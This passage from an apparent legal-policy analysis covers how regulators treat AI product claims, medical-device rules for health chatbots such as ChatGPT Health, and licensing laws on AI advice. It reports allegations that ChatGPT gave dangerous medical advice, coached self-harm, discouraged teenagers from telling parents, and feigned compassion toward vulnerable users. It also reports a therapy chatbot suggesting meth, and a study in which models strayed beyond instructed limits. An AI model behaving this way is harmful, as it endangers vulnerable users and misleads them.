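Texas reached a more ambitious settlement in September 2024 with Pieces Technologies, whose software summarises patients' records for hospital staff. The company had advertised a "severe hallucination rate" of less than one in 100,000, and the state's attorney general alleged that the figure was probably inaccurate. Pieces denied wrongdoing and paid no penalty. It agreed that if it advertises such figures, it will explain what they mean and how it calculated them, or hire an independent auditor to check its performance. It must also tell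 hospitals about known and reasonably foreseeable harmful uses of its products. This duty may protect patients even if the software stays the same, because a nurse who knows which kinds of summary tend to go wrong can check those against the record.

The FTC's order against Rytr went furthest because it banned a function of the product. Rytr sold an AI writing assistant that could generate customer reviews with specific details the user hadn't supplied. The FTC argued in 2024 that this gave users the means to deceive shoppers, and the settlement barred the company from offering any service that generates reviews.

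| Company | What the regulator objected to | Payment | Main requirement |
|---|---|---|---|
| DoNotPay | "Robot lawyer" claims | $193,000 | Evidence before claims; email to customers |
| Workado | 98% accuracy claim | None | Evidence before claims |
| Pieces (Texas) | Claimed error rate | None | Explain the figures or hire an auditor; warn hospitals of risks |
| Rytr | Generating fake reviews | None | Stop offering the function (later set aside) |

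### Weaker claims or better products

A company under an order like DoNotPay's can comply by weakening its claim, or by testing the product and improving it until the claim is true. Rewriting a web page takes an afternoon, while paying lawyers to grade several hundred demand letters and then fixing the problems they find could take months. A company considering only time and money would therefore weaken the claim.

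Market pressure can encourage companies to make forbidden claims, because those claims may be what sells the product. Few people will pay for an AI detector whose maker won't say how accurate it is. If the FTC reliably stopped companies from inventing accuracy figures, a company with a real figure would have an advantage, and its competitors would have a reason to improve. But this works only if enforcement is common enough to worry companies that invent figures. DLA Piper's *FTC AI-washing action underscores enforcement in business-to-business context* (2026) counts thirteen such cases between 2024 and May 2026, which is very few for a market this size.

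The duty to keep records could discourage testing. For five years after it last makes a claim, DoNotPay must keep any test in its possession that contradicts the claim. This is a sensible way to catch companies that lie, but a company that plans to advertise cautiously may prefer not to know how its product performs. Ball and Ramakrishnan identified a similar problem with rules that are triggered by discovering a dangerous ability.

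A narrower claim can still protect people, even if the product stays the same. The FTC alleged that Workado had built its detector for academic writing. If the tool was 98 percent accurate on student essays, and Workado limited its claim to those essays, employers would know not to use it on job applications, and fewer people would be falsely accused. Deleting the figure would help less, because employers might still assume that the detector works.

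### FTC policy in 2026

On 22 December 2025 the FTC set aside its order against Rytr. Krawiec says the agency appears to have done this on its own initiative only once or twice in the previous two decades. President Trump's AI Action Plan had directed the agency to review orders that "unduly burden AI innovation". The FTC said the original complaint had not described a violation, since a tool isn't illegal merely because someone might use it for fraud. Krawiec sees a split forming, in which the FTC has largely stopped pursuing companies over what their AI products can do but still pursues false statements about them.

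There is a decent argument for that choice, since almost any writing tool can produce a fake review, and a ban on tools with illegal uses would reach far beyond Rytr. But the FTC alleged in its complaint both that the tool was open to abuse and that it invented material details unrelated to the user's input, which an honest reviewer has little use for. A narrower order against inventing details might have met the FTC's later objection about lawful uses while still changing the product.

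In May 2026 the FTC announced settlements with CMG Media Corporation and two smaller marketing firms over a service called "Active Listening". The firms allegedly told small businesses that AI would pick up relevant conversations through smart devices and use them to target advertisements, with the consent of the people it overheard. According to the FTC, no such tool existed, and the companies were reselling email lists at a large markup. The proposed orders would require the firms to pay $930,000 in total and forbid them from misrepresenting the services. The public was better off without a working version, which would have listened to people's conversations.

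The case also shows the limits of the FTC's power to recover money. DLA Piper explains that without a settlement, the agency would have had to win a final administrative order and then bring a second case in federal court. That presumably helps companies bargain for small payments.

The law firm Holland & Knight saw no sign of a retreat from claims cases by August. Fleischaker (2026), in *"Operation AI Comply" 2 Years Later*, puts the number of AI-washing cases at more than a dozen in 2025 alone, which is hard to square with DLA Piper's count and suggests that lawyers disagree about what belongs in the category. Both cite testimony from April 2026 in which the FTC's chairman, Andrew Ferguson, presented the cases as a way to help the AI market grow. (The Securities and Exchange Commission brings its own cases over false AI claims to investors.)

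### The states' suits against OpenAI

States have their own consumer protection laws, many of which ban unfair practices as well as deceptive ones. On 14 October 2026, Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia used such laws to sue OpenAI over ChatGPT, each filing its own complaint in a separate state court. Iowa's attorney general, Brenna Bird, said that suing separately let each state rely on its own law (Opsahl, 2026, *Kansas AG moves to sue OpenAI over safety of ChatGPT*).

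Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho and Montana allege that OpenAI made misleading statements to the public about ChatGPT's safety, and Bird accuses the company of calling the product safe while it gives dangerous medical advice. These deception allegations are much like the case against DoNotPay. OpenAI could avoid similar allegations in the future by promising less, and some of its language is already careful. *Eight states sue OpenAI saying ChatGPT hurt kids and lied to adults* (Levy, 2026) reports that the company describes its safeguards for teenagers as designed to "reduce exposure" to harmful content, which is much easier to support than a claim that ChatGPT is safe.

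The harm allegations concern ChatGPT's behavior, which OpenAI could not change by advertising it differently. Iowa's suit alleges that ChatGPT gives dangerous medical advice, encourages paranoia and coaches people to hurt others or kill themselves. Arizona's alleges that it encourages teenagers to share personal information and sometimes discourages them from telling parents, friends or the authorities. Iowa's petition also cites parents who say their teenage son died after taking a combination of drugs that ChatGPT had told him was safe.

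Two of Iowa's allegations fall between how OpenAI describes ChatGPT and how ChatGPT behaves. The state says OpenAI failed to provide proper warnings or restrictions. OpenAI could add warnings without changing the product, but adding restrictions would change it. The state also says ChatGPT pretends to be compassionate while preying on vulnerable people. Because the alleged deception is in the model's own output, OpenAI would have to retrain or filter the model to comply.

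*OpenAI faces suits for harming kids in Iowa, Kansas, Nebraska, West Virginia* (Carolino, 2026) lists the laws that the four states invoke, and nearly all are general consumer protection laws. The exception is Nebraska's Age-Appropriate Online Design Code Act, which regulates how online services treat minors. Nebraska can therefore challenge the product's design directly, while the other states have to fit their complaints about harm into laws on fair dealing with customers.

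Florida's suit against OpenAI, filed in June, separates false statements from harmful conduct more clearly. PPC Land reports ten counts under the state's deceptive and unfair practices law and several other headings. Fraudulent misrepresentation concerns what OpenAI said, while negligence, strict liability and public nuisance can succeed even if OpenAI never made a false statement. EPIC says Florida wants the court to stop OpenAI from misrepresenting ChatGPT as safe and to restrict how it collects and processes children's data.

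Two more states sued OpenAI on 17 November. California accuses the company of making deceptive safety claims and creating a public nuisance, according to Scripps News' *California AG calls OpenAI a 'public nuisance' in new lawsuit* (2026). Oregon accuses it of endangering children and lying to parents, and is seeking $2.035 billion, according to the state justice department's announcement, *AG Rayfield Launches "Keeping Kids Safe" Initiative, Takes Action Against OpenAI* (Duncan, 2026).

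Scripps News' *OpenAI faces lawsuits from 8 states over ChatGPT's impact on children* (2026) reports that the eight October suits seek court-ordered safeguards as well as financial penalties. If a state proves only deception, OpenAI can argue, as the FTC did in DoNotPay's case, that the remedy should match the charge and cover only advertising. A settlement can go beyond advertising. In August, Meta agreed to stronger child-safety measures on Facebook and Instagram in an $18 billion settlement with nearly every state, and OpenAI may likewise accept changes to ChatGPT that a court would not order for false advertising alone.

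## How a maker's stated purpose decides whether health AI is a medical device

After an FTC case, a company can often comply by making a weaker claim. In medical device law, a weaker claim may also remove the product from safety review. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) treats software as a medical device if its maker intends it for a medical purpose. Device makers must register their products, meet manufacturing standards, report safety problems and, for many products, get the FDA's permission before selling them. A company that sells the same software for a non-medical purpose may have to do none of this.

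### How the FDA establishes intended use

The federal statute defines a device as a machine or similar article "intended for use in the diagnosis of disease or other conditions", or in treating or preventing disease. It also covers articles intended to affect the structure or functions of the body. Whether a product counts as a device therefore depends almost entirely on what its maker intends.

Under the Code of Federal Regulations' *Meaning of intended uses* (2021), the FDA looks for "objective intent", which it can infer from evidence such as labels, advertisements and other statements, the product's design, and the circumstances in which the company distributes it. The FDA can also consider whether the company knows that people use the product for a purpose it doesn't advertise.

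The rule limits this last kind of evidence. If a company already has authorisation for a device, the FDA won't infer a new intended use solely because the company knows that health care providers use the device that way. This protects the maker of an approved scanner when doctors find another use for it. The limit would be little help to OpenAI, since ChatGPT isn't an authorised device and most people who ask it about their health aren't clinicians.

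The law firm Sidley's *Five Ways FDA's New Final Rule on Intended Use* (2021) lists other evidence that the FDA believes it can use, including internal documents, instructions to sales staff and claims that never reached the public. However, an article in The National Law Review about an older version of the rule found that courts had nearly always determined intended use from a company's promotional claims. Under the written rule, both a company's claims and its conduct can help determine whether its product is a medical device, but a company that chooses its words carefully has had a good chance of winning in court.

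### The wellness exclusion

In 2016 Congress excluded from the definition of a medical device software that encourages a healthy lifestyle and is unrelated to diagnosing or treating disease. FDA's *General Wellness* (2026), guidance issued on 6 January, explains how the agency interprets this exclusion and sets out a broader policy of not regulating low-risk wellness products, even if some are technically devices.

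Much of the FDA's guidance is about wording. An app that claims to "manage stress" is a wellness product. An app that tracks sleep and exercise can claim that tracking them, as part of a healthy lifestyle, "may help living well with anxiety" and still be a wellness product. If its maker claims that it helps treat an anxiety disorder, the wellness policy no longer applies. All three claims could describe the same app. When a claim mentions a disease, the FDA says makers should use the phrases "may help to reduce the risk of" or "may help living well with".

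Rewording a product's stated purpose doesn't help if the product isn't low-risk, for example because it pierces the skin or uses a laser. But this risk test suits hardware better than software, where the main danger is a wrong answer. The FDA acknowledges that an exercise tracker may be inaccurate, yet considers the risk acceptable when the maker doesn't claim anything about disease. So even the risk assessment depends partly on the claim.

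The 2026 revision extended the policy to wearables that estimate blood pressure, blood glucose and similar measurements without piercing the skin. The law firm Cooley, in *FDA Opens Aperture for Wearables in Latest General Wellness Guidance* (2026), attributes the change to a shift in what the agency considers low-risk. The maker must intend the readings only for wellness and must not present the product as a substitute for an authorised device. If the numbers resemble those doctors use, the maker must have validated them through its own tests or published research.

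A wearable can lose this treatment because of its advertising, its interface or what it does. Claims of "medical grade" accuracy disqualify it, as do diagnostic thresholds and alerts that recommend specific clinical action. The wearable may suggest that seeing a health professional could be helpful, but it may not name a disease or call the reading abnormal. This gives makers an awkward incentive to tell users less when a watch detects dangerously high blood pressure, because doing so keeps the watch outside device regulation.

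### Software for doctors and software for patients

Congress also excluded some "clinical decision support", software that helps health professionals decide on care, from the definition of a medical device. FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (revised January 2026) sets out four conditions for this exclusion. The software must not analyse medical images or signals such as heart traces. It must work from medical information, such as a patient's record or clinical guidelines. It must support a professional's decision without replacing their judgement, and let them check the basis for its recommendations.

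The last condition excludes software for emergencies, because a doctor treating a suspected stroke has no time to check how an algorithm reached its answer. Makers also need more than a disclaimer to meet the condition. The FDA recommends that they describe the data behind the software and the results of any validation studies, so that doctors can check its answers.

Covington's *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026) describes complaints that the 2022 version added conditions with little basis in the statute. Under the new version, the FDA still considers software that gives one specific answer to fall outside the statute's exclusion, but it will not enforce the device rules if only one option is clinically appropriate and the software meets the other conditions. An example is a program that recommends a particular antibiotic for a doctor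 to consider.

The exclusion doesn't cover patients. The FDA says that software giving recommendations to patients or their carers meets the definition of a device. In practice it leaves many such functions alone, and FDA examples on a separate list include symptom checklists that suggest possible conditions and questionnaires that recommend a suitable type of clinic or hospital. The agency's treatment of medicines shows how finely these rules divide similar functions:

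| Function | User | FDA position |
|---|---|---|
| Lists known interactions between drugs | Health professional | Not a device if it meets all four conditions |
| Reports interactions using the person's details and current drugs | Patient | May be a device, but the FDA doesn't enforce the rules |
| Calculates an insulin dose before a meal | Patient | A device that the FDA oversees |

Under this distinction, a chatbot could warn the man who takes warfarin about ibuprofen without drawing FDA scrutiny, but software designed to calculate his doses probably would draw it. The distinction works best for software with a fixed function, whereas a chatbot can give him the warning in one message and the dose in the next.

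The FDA's commissioner said the January revisions would "cut unnecessary regulation and promote innovation" in AI, according to *A Busy Day in the (CDRH) Neighborhood* (Gonzalez and Newberger, 2026). The agency issued them without asking for public comment, which the two lawyers thought unusual for changes of this size. Neither revised document addresses chatbots.

### Whoop's blood pressure readings

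The FDA had taken a much stricter view of wellness claims six months earlier. Whoop sells a wristband whose Blood Pressure Insights feature gives users a daily estimate of their blood pressure. The company argued that this was a wellness feature. The FDA told Whoop in its *Warning Letter* (2025), sent on 14 July, that the feature was a medical device and that selling it without authorisation was illegal.

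The FDA relied mainly on what the feature did. It argued that a blood pressure reading is "inherently associated" with diagnosing high or low blood pressure, whether or not the seller mentions either condition. It had previously cleared blood pressure monitors whose labels didn't mention diagnosis. It also cited the feature's design, which showed each reading on a green, yellow and orange gauge with a target range.

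Claims on Whoop's own website weakened its position. The site promised "medical-grade health & performance insights" and said that higher blood pressure might indicate poor sleep. The FDA said the company's disclaimers could not outweigh the feature's design, and it pointed to people who were using the feature to monitor their hypertension. This is the clearest official rejection of the idea that a maker can settle intended use with a disclaimer.

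The FDA also rejected the argument that the feature was low-risk. Someone with high blood pressure who gets a falsely low reading may put off treatment, and the agency listed stroke, heart attack and kidney failure among the possible consequences.

In *Blood Pressure Rising*, Gonzalez, Petrikovsky and Newberger (2025) called this an aggressive approach. They noted that less than a month earlier the health secretary, Robert F. Kennedy, had told a House committee that he wanted all Americans to use wearables, and had included Whoop's among his examples. Their criticism has some force, because Congress made the exclusion depend on what the software is for, but if a measurement is inherently diagnostic, no wording could make it a wellness feature.

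The FDA then largely abandoned its position in the January 2026 guidance. The guidance's examples of low-risk wellness products include a wristband that reports sleep, pulse and blood pressure, provided the maker has validated the blood pressure values. In FDA's *Closeout Letter* (2026), dated 17 June, the agency told Whoop that it did not intend to enforce the device rules against the modified feature, citing both the new guidance and Whoop's changes to the product and its labelling.

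The FDA did not describe those changes, so it is hard to say how much the warning improved the feature. Whoop would at least have had to stop calling it "medical-grade" to fit the new policy. A falsely low reading is as dangerous as it was in 2025, and users now rely for protection on the condition that makers validate their numbers. A company can't meet that condition by rewording a web page, because it concerns performance. But the FDA doesn't check the evidence before the product goes on sale.

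### ChatGPT Health

OpenAI announced ChatGPT Health on 7 January 2026, the day after the FDA published both guidance documents. It is a separate space within ChatGPT for conversations about health. Users can connect their medical records and apps such as Apple Health and MyFitnessPal, and the chatbot uses this information in its answers. OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT Health* (2026) suggests asking "How's my cholesterol trending?" or requesting a summary of recent blood tests before an appointment. The company says over 230 million people a week already ask ChatGPT about health and wellness.

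On the same page, OpenAI states that Health is "not intended for diagnosis or treatment" and that it supports medical care without replacing it. If its statements settled the matter, OpenAI would have a good case that ChatGPT Health falls outside device regulation.

In the Petrie-Flom Center's *Health AI Chatbots are Legally Medical Devices*, Quincy Martin and Alex Peile argue that a maker's stated purpose doesn't settle whether its product is a medical device. They point out that the FDA can consider a product's design and known use as well as its marketing. People will ask a chatbot about a lingering cough or a worrying blemish to avoid the cost of seeing a doctor, and OpenAI knows that its users ask health questions. Martin and Peile argue that if the company hasn't built the product to refuse such requests, that is a design choice and therefore evidence of its intent.

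Their last step goes too far, because a search engine doesn't refuse questions about blemishes either, and few people would call it a medical device. OpenAI's description of what it did build is better evidence. The company says feedback from more than 260 physicians shaped, among other things, how urgently the model encourages people to see a clinician. Deciding how urgently someone with particular symptoms needs care is a medical judgement. Connecting the chatbot to a person's test results also makes its answers much more specific than a search engine's.

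Information Age's *Would you trust ChatGPT with your medical data?* reported that promotional material showed users asking for ways to relieve symptoms. That is hard to reconcile with the statement that the product isn't for treatment, and it is the kind of evidence courts have been most willing to accept.

OpenAI could reply that explaining a cholesterol result is education, and that helping someone prepare for an appointment leaves the diagnosis to the doctor. That reasonably describes many of the uses on its page. But the FDA assesses software function by function, and one medical function can be enough to bring part of a product under its rules. On the agency's reading of the statute, at least some of what ChatGPT Health does for patients probably meets the definition of a device, though whether the FDA should act on this is a harder question.

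### What chatbots do when told to stay within the rules

A company might try to keep a chatbot outside device regulation by instructing it to give only the kind of support that the FDA excludes. Weissman, Mankowitz and Kanter (2025), in *Unregulated Large Language Models Produce Medical Device-Like Output*, tested whether this works. They gave GPT-4 and Llama-3 simulated cases in which a clinician described a patient, asked for advice, and then asked for more as the patient's condition changed. The prompts included one or more examples of answers that would count as non-device support under FDA guidance. Because these models can answer the same question differently, they ran every combination five times and calculated how often the answers met the FDA's criteria for a device.

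Both models readily gave device-like advice despite the examples, especially in emergencies. In Penn LDI's *How AI's Growing Role in Nursing Raises Questions About Safety*, Weissman describes a case of likely cardiac arrest. Both models recommended calling emergency services and giving aspirin, which a bystander could reasonably do. They also recommended oxygen, and Llama-3 suggested placing an intravenous catheter, which requires training.

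The experiment doesn't establish that either model was legally a device, because that depends on the maker's intent as well as the output. But it weakens the argument that a maker can control what a chatbot is for by describing its purpose, at least for these two models. A direct instruction with examples didn't keep them within the exclusion, so a sentence on a product page wouldn't either.

GPT-4 and Llama-3 are now several generations old, so the study's rates shouldn't be applied to today's models. Newer models tend to follow instructions better and might stay within the limits if a developer trained them to. The legal test has also changed, and the FDA now tolerates some single recommendations that it might have objected to under the 2022 guidance. Advice to clinicians in emergencies, where the models did worst, still fails the test.

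There is also evidence that developers became less cautious after GPT-4. *A Systematic Analysis of Declining Medical Safety Messaging in Generative AI Models* (2025) measured how often models included a medical disclaimer when answering health questions or interpreting medical images. The share of language models' answers with a disclaimer fell from 26.3 percent in 2022 to 0.97 percent in 2025. A statement such as "not intended for diagnosis" may therefore appear on the product page but almost nowhere in the conversations. Leaving out the disclaimer doesn't necessarily make an answer device-like, and the newer answers may well be more accurate than the older ones.

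### The case for FDA restraint

The best argument for leaving ChatGPT Health alone is that people will ask a chatbot about their health anyway. If the FDA forced OpenAI to withdraw Health until it passed a review, many users would ask ordinary ChatGPT the same questions, without the extra privacy protections. Its answers might be worse because it wouldn't have their records. To prevent this, the agency would also have to regulate ordinary ChatGPT and every other general chatbot that answers medical questions.

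It isn't clear what a review of such a product would test. The FDA normally authorises a device for a particular use, such as detecting strokes on brain scans, based on the maker's evidence for that use. Because a chatbot's uses aren't limited in this way, Weissman suggests a new type of authorisation for "generalized" decision support, though he doubts that anyone yet knows how to ensure safety across such a broad range of questions. The *Evidence Synthesis of the Ethical and Legal Challenges of Generative Artificial Intelligence* notes that device regulators also expect makers to assess and validate changes in a controlled way, which would be a considerable burden for companies that update their models every few months.

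Restraint would also fit how the FDA treats simpler software. The agency already leaves alone programs that list possible conditions from a set of symptoms or advise patients on when to consult a professional, and much of what ChatGPT Health does is similar. The resemblance is imperfect because a checklist can give only the answers its developers wrote. The FDA's *Does Device Software Functions and Mobile Medical Applications Guidance Apply?* is also lenient on self-management software only if it doesn't suggest specific treatments, and a chatbot may suggest one whenever a user asks.

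Critics object that the FDA hasn't openly made this case. Chris Robertson, a law professor at Boston University, told Payne (2026), in *Health Chatbot Disputes Spark Questions Of Oversight*, that the agency was giving companies "carte blanche" although Congress had clearly given it authority. The FDA declined to tell Payne whether it regulates AI doctor chatbots. Restraint is easier to defend when the agency explains it, because companies then know which functions would lead the agency to step in. At present, a careful developer can't tell whether the FDA approves of its approach or hasn't yet considered it.

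On 18 August 2026 the FDA (2026) published a discussion paper seeking advice on generative AI in medical devices, covering how to assess risk, what to test before sale and what to monitor afterwards. According to the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Chamber Comments on FDA's Generative AI Medical Device Framework* (2026), the paper proposes judging risk by how independently a device acts and how serious a wrong output would be. Neither criterion depends on how the maker describes the device. But the Chamber, a business lobby, wants the FDA to confirm that the framework doesn't cover software outside the statutory definition of a device. If the agency agrees, intended use will still decide which products it assesses under the framework.

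*How should the FDA regulate generative AI in medtech?* (Reuter, 2026) reports that the FDA received hundreds of comments. Provider groups want developers to be responsible for the safety and performance of generative AI tools because they believe developers are best placed to evaluate them, according to *Developers, not doctors, should be held accountable for generative AI medical devices* (Vaidya, 2026). Law360's *FDA 'Competency' Take On AI Regs Sparks Legal Concerns* reports that some lawyers doubt the FDA has authority over AI that can do a doctor's job, because the states regulate the practice of medicine.

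### Intended purpose in Europe

EU law gives the maker's words more weight than American law does. The Medical Device Regulation, which has applied since 2021, defines a product's intended purpose by what the manufacturer states on the label, in the instructions, in promotional material and in its clinical evaluation. The definition doesn't mention uses the manufacturer merely knows about, as the American rule does. The EU's Court of Justice took a similar view of the previous law in *Brain Products v BioSemi* (2012). BioSemi sold equipment that recorded brain activity, and a competitor argued that the equipment needed certification as a medical device. The court held that such equipment is a medical device only if its manufacturer intends it for a medical purpose.

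When a maker does intend a medical purpose, EU law can be stricter than American law. In *Snitem* (2017), the same court held that software which uses a patient's data to detect drug interactions and excessive doses is a medical device. The FDA does not treat much of the equivalent software for doctors as a device.

The AI Act adds further duties for "high-risk" systems, including risk management, human oversight and standards of accuracy. A health system can become high-risk in two main ways. It may be a medical device, or a safety component of one, that needs an outside body's assessment before sale, which is true of most software for diagnosis or treatment. Or it may have a purpose on the Act's own list, such as sorting emergency patients by urgency. Both tests depend on the purpose that the provider specifies in its instructions, promotional material and technical documentation. (Separate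 duties for general-purpose models depend partly on computing power.)

Suppose the provider of a general chatbot forbids medical use in its terms, and a hospital uses it to sort emergency patients anyway. Under Article 25 of the Act, a business that changes a system's purpose so that it becomes high-risk takes on the provider's duties. The hospital would then be responsible for a model it didn't build and can't fully inspect. That should discourage hospitals from such use, and gives the chatbot's provider a strong reason to keep the exclusion in its terms.

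The Act's duties for people who use AI systems don't apply to personal, non-professional use, so a patient who asks the same chatbot whether chest pain is an emergency takes on no duties. If the provider's terms validly exclude medical use, the provider has no high-risk duties either. Regulators could argue that the exclusion isn't valid where the company's advertising encourages medical questions, because promotional material also counts towards the intended purpose. They would find it much harder to challenge a provider that keeps its advertising consistent with its terms.

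The Act required the Commission to publish guidelines on the high-risk test, with practical examples, by 2 February 2026, but the Commission missed that deadline. Under the original timetable, the duties for systems on the Act's list would have started in August 2026 and those for medical devices in August 2027. In November 2025 the Commission proposed postponing them to December 2027 and August 2028 at the latest. The Medical Device Regulation applies in the meantime.

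OpenAI did not offer ChatGPT Health in the European Economic Area, Switzerland or the UK at launch. It gave no reason, and privacy law may have influenced the decision as much as medical device law. People there could still ask ordinary ChatGPT about their test results.

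## When giving medical, psychological or legal advice is itself regulated

Medical device law often depends on what a maker says its product is for, whereas laws on professional practice mostly depend on what somebody did. In New York, practising medicine means diagnosing, treating, operating or prescribing for a disease, injury or other physical condition. Anyone who does this without a licence commits a crime, even if they tell the patient that they aren't a doctor. Read literally, the definition covers a father who decides that his daughter's rash is chickenpox. Prosecutors don't charge parents for this, but a company that answers millions of such questions is harder for them to overlook.

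### Information and advice

Legislatures have largely left courts to define the practice of law. In 1965 Norman Dacey published *How to Avoid Probate!*, a book of legal forms with instructions, and the New York County Lawyers' Association sued to stop him selling it. The state's highest court sided with Dacey in 1967 because he sold the book to the public and had no relationship with any particular reader. Courts in many states similarly let people provide general legal information without a licence, but often require one for advice applied to a particular person's facts.

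Two pairs of questions show how well the line works:

| | General question | Question about one person's facts |
|---|---|---|
| Medical | Can people on warfarin take ibuprofen? | I take warfarin and my knee hurts. Can I take ibuprofen? |
| Legal | Can someone reopen a claim after signing a release? | I signed this release last January. Can I reopen my claim? |

Good answers to the two medical questions are almost the same: avoid the combination and ask a pharmacist about another painkiller. The answer becomes advice rather than information when the chatbot writes "you" instead of "people". The legal questions differ more, because the general one takes little skill to answer (usually not, unless there was fraud or something similar), while the answer to the personal one depends on the wording of the release and on what the claimant knew when signing it. The distinction between information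 and advice therefore reflects a difference in difficulty mainly in the legal questions.

A book can't adapt to its reader's circumstances, and a client who walks into a law office plainly wants advice, but a chat can drift from general information to individual advice. Suppose a user mentions on Monday that he takes warfarin and asks on Thursday for the normal dose of ibuprofen. A chatbot that sticks to general information will give him the ordinary adult dose. If it remembers the warfarin and warns him about taking the two together, it is applying the facts of his case, which licensing laws tend to reserve for licensed professionals.

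In 1999 a federal court held that Quicken Family Lawyer, a program that filled in legal forms from the user's answers, amounted to practising law without a licence. The Texas legislature promptly exempted books, forms and software that clearly and conspicuously state that they are no substitute for a lawyer's advice. The legality of those products then depended on a disclaimer rather than on what they did, as one would expect if the boilerplate charge is right.

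### New York's S7263

A New York bill that originally restricted the advice chatbots could give now restricts what they can claim to be. Gonzalez (2026), in *NY State Senator Kristen Gonzalez on her bill to address AI Chatbots*, presented her bill, S7263, as a measure against chatbots that impersonate licensed professionals. The original text, the New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2025), went much further and barred a chatbot from giving any "substantive response, information, or advice" that would be a crime under the state's licensing laws if a person gave it. It covered thirteen groups of professions, from medicine and pharmacy to engineering and social work, and a parallel clause covered law.

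A chatbot could therefore have broken the rule without using a fake credential or falsely claiming a licence. Bloomberg Government's *New York's Bid to Ban AI Chatbot Legal Advice Has Serious Flaws* calls this the bill's most serious flaw. The first Assembly version also barred "any medical or psychological advice", according to the New York State Senate's *Assembly Bill A6545A* (2025), which would seem to include telling someone with a fever to drink water.

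The word "substantive" did little to narrow the original Senate bill, which didn't define it. Holland & Knight (2026) expected the bill's effect to depend on how courts interpreted that word, what counted as "practice", and who counted as a "proprietor", the party the bill made liable. A proprietor was anyone who owned, operated or deployed the chatbot, but not an outside developer that licensed its technology to a proprietor. If a clinic put a chatbot built on OpenAI's model on its website, the clinic would have been liable, not OpenAI. OpenAI would have been the proprietor of ChatGPT itself. This would have put the risk on the business that chose to offer the service, though a small clinic is much less able than OpenAI to find out when the model gives bad advice.

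The bill also required proprietors to tell users that they were dealing with an AI, in type no smaller than the largest other text on the website. But a proprietor could not escape liability "merely" by giving this notice. Under the bill, the company behind the chatbot in the warfarin case would have had to display the notice and would still have been liable for the dose.

In *S.7263 (Gonzalez) / A.65450-A (Zaccaro)*, the Business Council of New York State supported the aim of stopping fraudulent impersonation but opposed the bill as too broad, partly because it might restrict legitimate uses of AI by licensed professionals. The AI committee of the New York State Bar Association (2026) submitted a memo supporting the bill. Lawyers know better than most people how bad legal advice can harm a case, but they also compete with the chatbots the bill would have restricted.

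The remedy was narrower than the ban because only a person seeking actual damages could sue, and good advice rarely causes damage. A man who avoided ibuprofen because a chatbot warned him would have had nothing to claim, so in practice the bill looked more like liability for harmful answers than a ban on answering. That weakens the charge of overbreadth but doesn't refute it, because a company can't tell in advance which of a million answers will hurt someone, and one easy response is to stop giving specific answers on whole subjects. The bill also didn't require the person suing to be the person who got the advice, so a user's opponent in a lawsuit might have tried to use it too.

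Legislators then revised the New York State Assembly's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2025), replacing the ban on substantive responses with a ban on impersonating a practitioner. A later Assembly version added the word "knowingly". The New York State Senate adopted the same wording in May 2026.

| | Original S7263 (April 2025) | Amended S7263-A (May 2026) |
|---|---|---|
| What it bans | Substantive responses that would be unlicensed practice if a person gave them | Knowingly letting a chatbot impersonate a licensed professional |
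| Who can sue | Anyone with actual damages | The attorney general |
| What the company can owe | Damages, plus legal fees if the violation was wilful | Up to $15,000 a day |
| Notice that the chatbot is an AI | Required, but no defence | Required, but no defence |
| Users who deliberately get round safeguards | No exception | Company not liable |

The amended bill now matches its sponsor's description, except that it doesn't give people the right to seek damages, which she had said they should have. It treats companies as knowing that a chatbot can't lawfully practise a profession, but not as knowing what a chatbot says in a given conversation. A company could therefore still argue that it didn't know its model was calling itself a doctor.

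Notice to users would probably matter more under the amended bill, which rules it out as a defence only when it consists of telling people that the chatbot isn't human. A chatbot that says "I'm not a lawyer" before reviewing a lease is hardly impersonating one, so the amended bill would let it review the lease.

The Senate did not vote on either text. LegiScan's *NY S07263* (2025) shows that the bill went back to the Rules Committee on 5 June 2026, and legislators adjourned that week, according to MultiState's *New York Passes Sweeping AI Legislation Targeting Chatbots and Pricing*. The New York State Senate's *Senate Bill S7263A* (2025) still listed the bill in that committee in late November. The two-year session ends with the year, so unless legislators take up the bill in December, its sponsors will have to reintroduce it in 2027.

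### Illinois's ban on AI therapy

Illinois did restrict the service itself. The Illinois General Assembly's *Wellness and Oversight for Psychological Resources Act*, in force since August 2025, forbids anyone to "provide, advertise, or otherwise offer" therapy to the public, through AI or otherwise, unless a licensed professional conducts it. Each violation carries a fine of up to $10,000, depending partly on the harm. The state's licensing department, IDFPR (2025), cited a news report of a therapy chatbot that recommended "a small hit of meth" to a fictional former addict.

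The word "provide" covers what a company does, so removing the word "therapy" from an advertisement should not be enough to avoid the Act. But the Act defines therapy as services provided "to diagnose, treat, or improve" someone's mental health, so purpose also matters, and the company's own statements are evidence of purpose. The Act also exempts self-help materials that are open to the public and "do not purport to offer therapy". An app that teaches breathing exercises for panic attacks could fit both the definition and the exemption, and the way the company describes it might decide which applies.

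The Act restricts licensed therapists more than anyone else. They may not use AI to detect a client's emotions or let it take part in "therapeutic communication" with a client, which the Act defines to include offering reassurance or empathy to someone in distress. These specific limits don't apply to a company with no therapists. A general chatbot can therefore comfort a man after his divorce, but his therapist can't set up a supervised chatbot to do so between sessions.

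Two companies responded differently. Ash, an app marketed as the first AI designed for therapy, stopped people in Illinois from setting up a profile, according to Axios' *Illinois blocks AI from being your therapist* (2025). Earkick, whose chatbot looks like a cartoon panda, remained available there. Shastri (2025), in *People are talking to this AI startup's cartoon panda*, reports that Earkick's website changed its description of the panda from "Your empathetic AI counselor" to "chatbot for self care". The company at first avoided the word "therapist", then adopted such terms after users put them in reviews, so that the app would show up in searches. Its chief executive called the Illinois law "very muddy".

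Ash's withdrawal is good evidence that a practice law can do more than change how companies describe their products. It is less clear that the word "provide" caused the withdrawal, because Ash's slogan would have broken the ban on advertising anyway. Earkick changed its description, as critics expect companies to do under a claim-based rule, even though the law also regulates conduct. The company may have judged that its description mattered most because the law exempts self-help. It might lose that argument at a hearing.

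By November 2026, *The 7 states that ban AI therapy chatbots* (Ruder, 2026) counted Colorado, Maine, Rhode Island, Tennessee and Vermont alongside Illinois and Nevada. These laws differ more than the word "ban" suggests. Tennessee's law restricts claims, and MultiState's *How States Are Regulating AI Mental Health Chatbots* groups Idaho's law with Tennessee's.

### Unlicensed-practice claims against OpenAI

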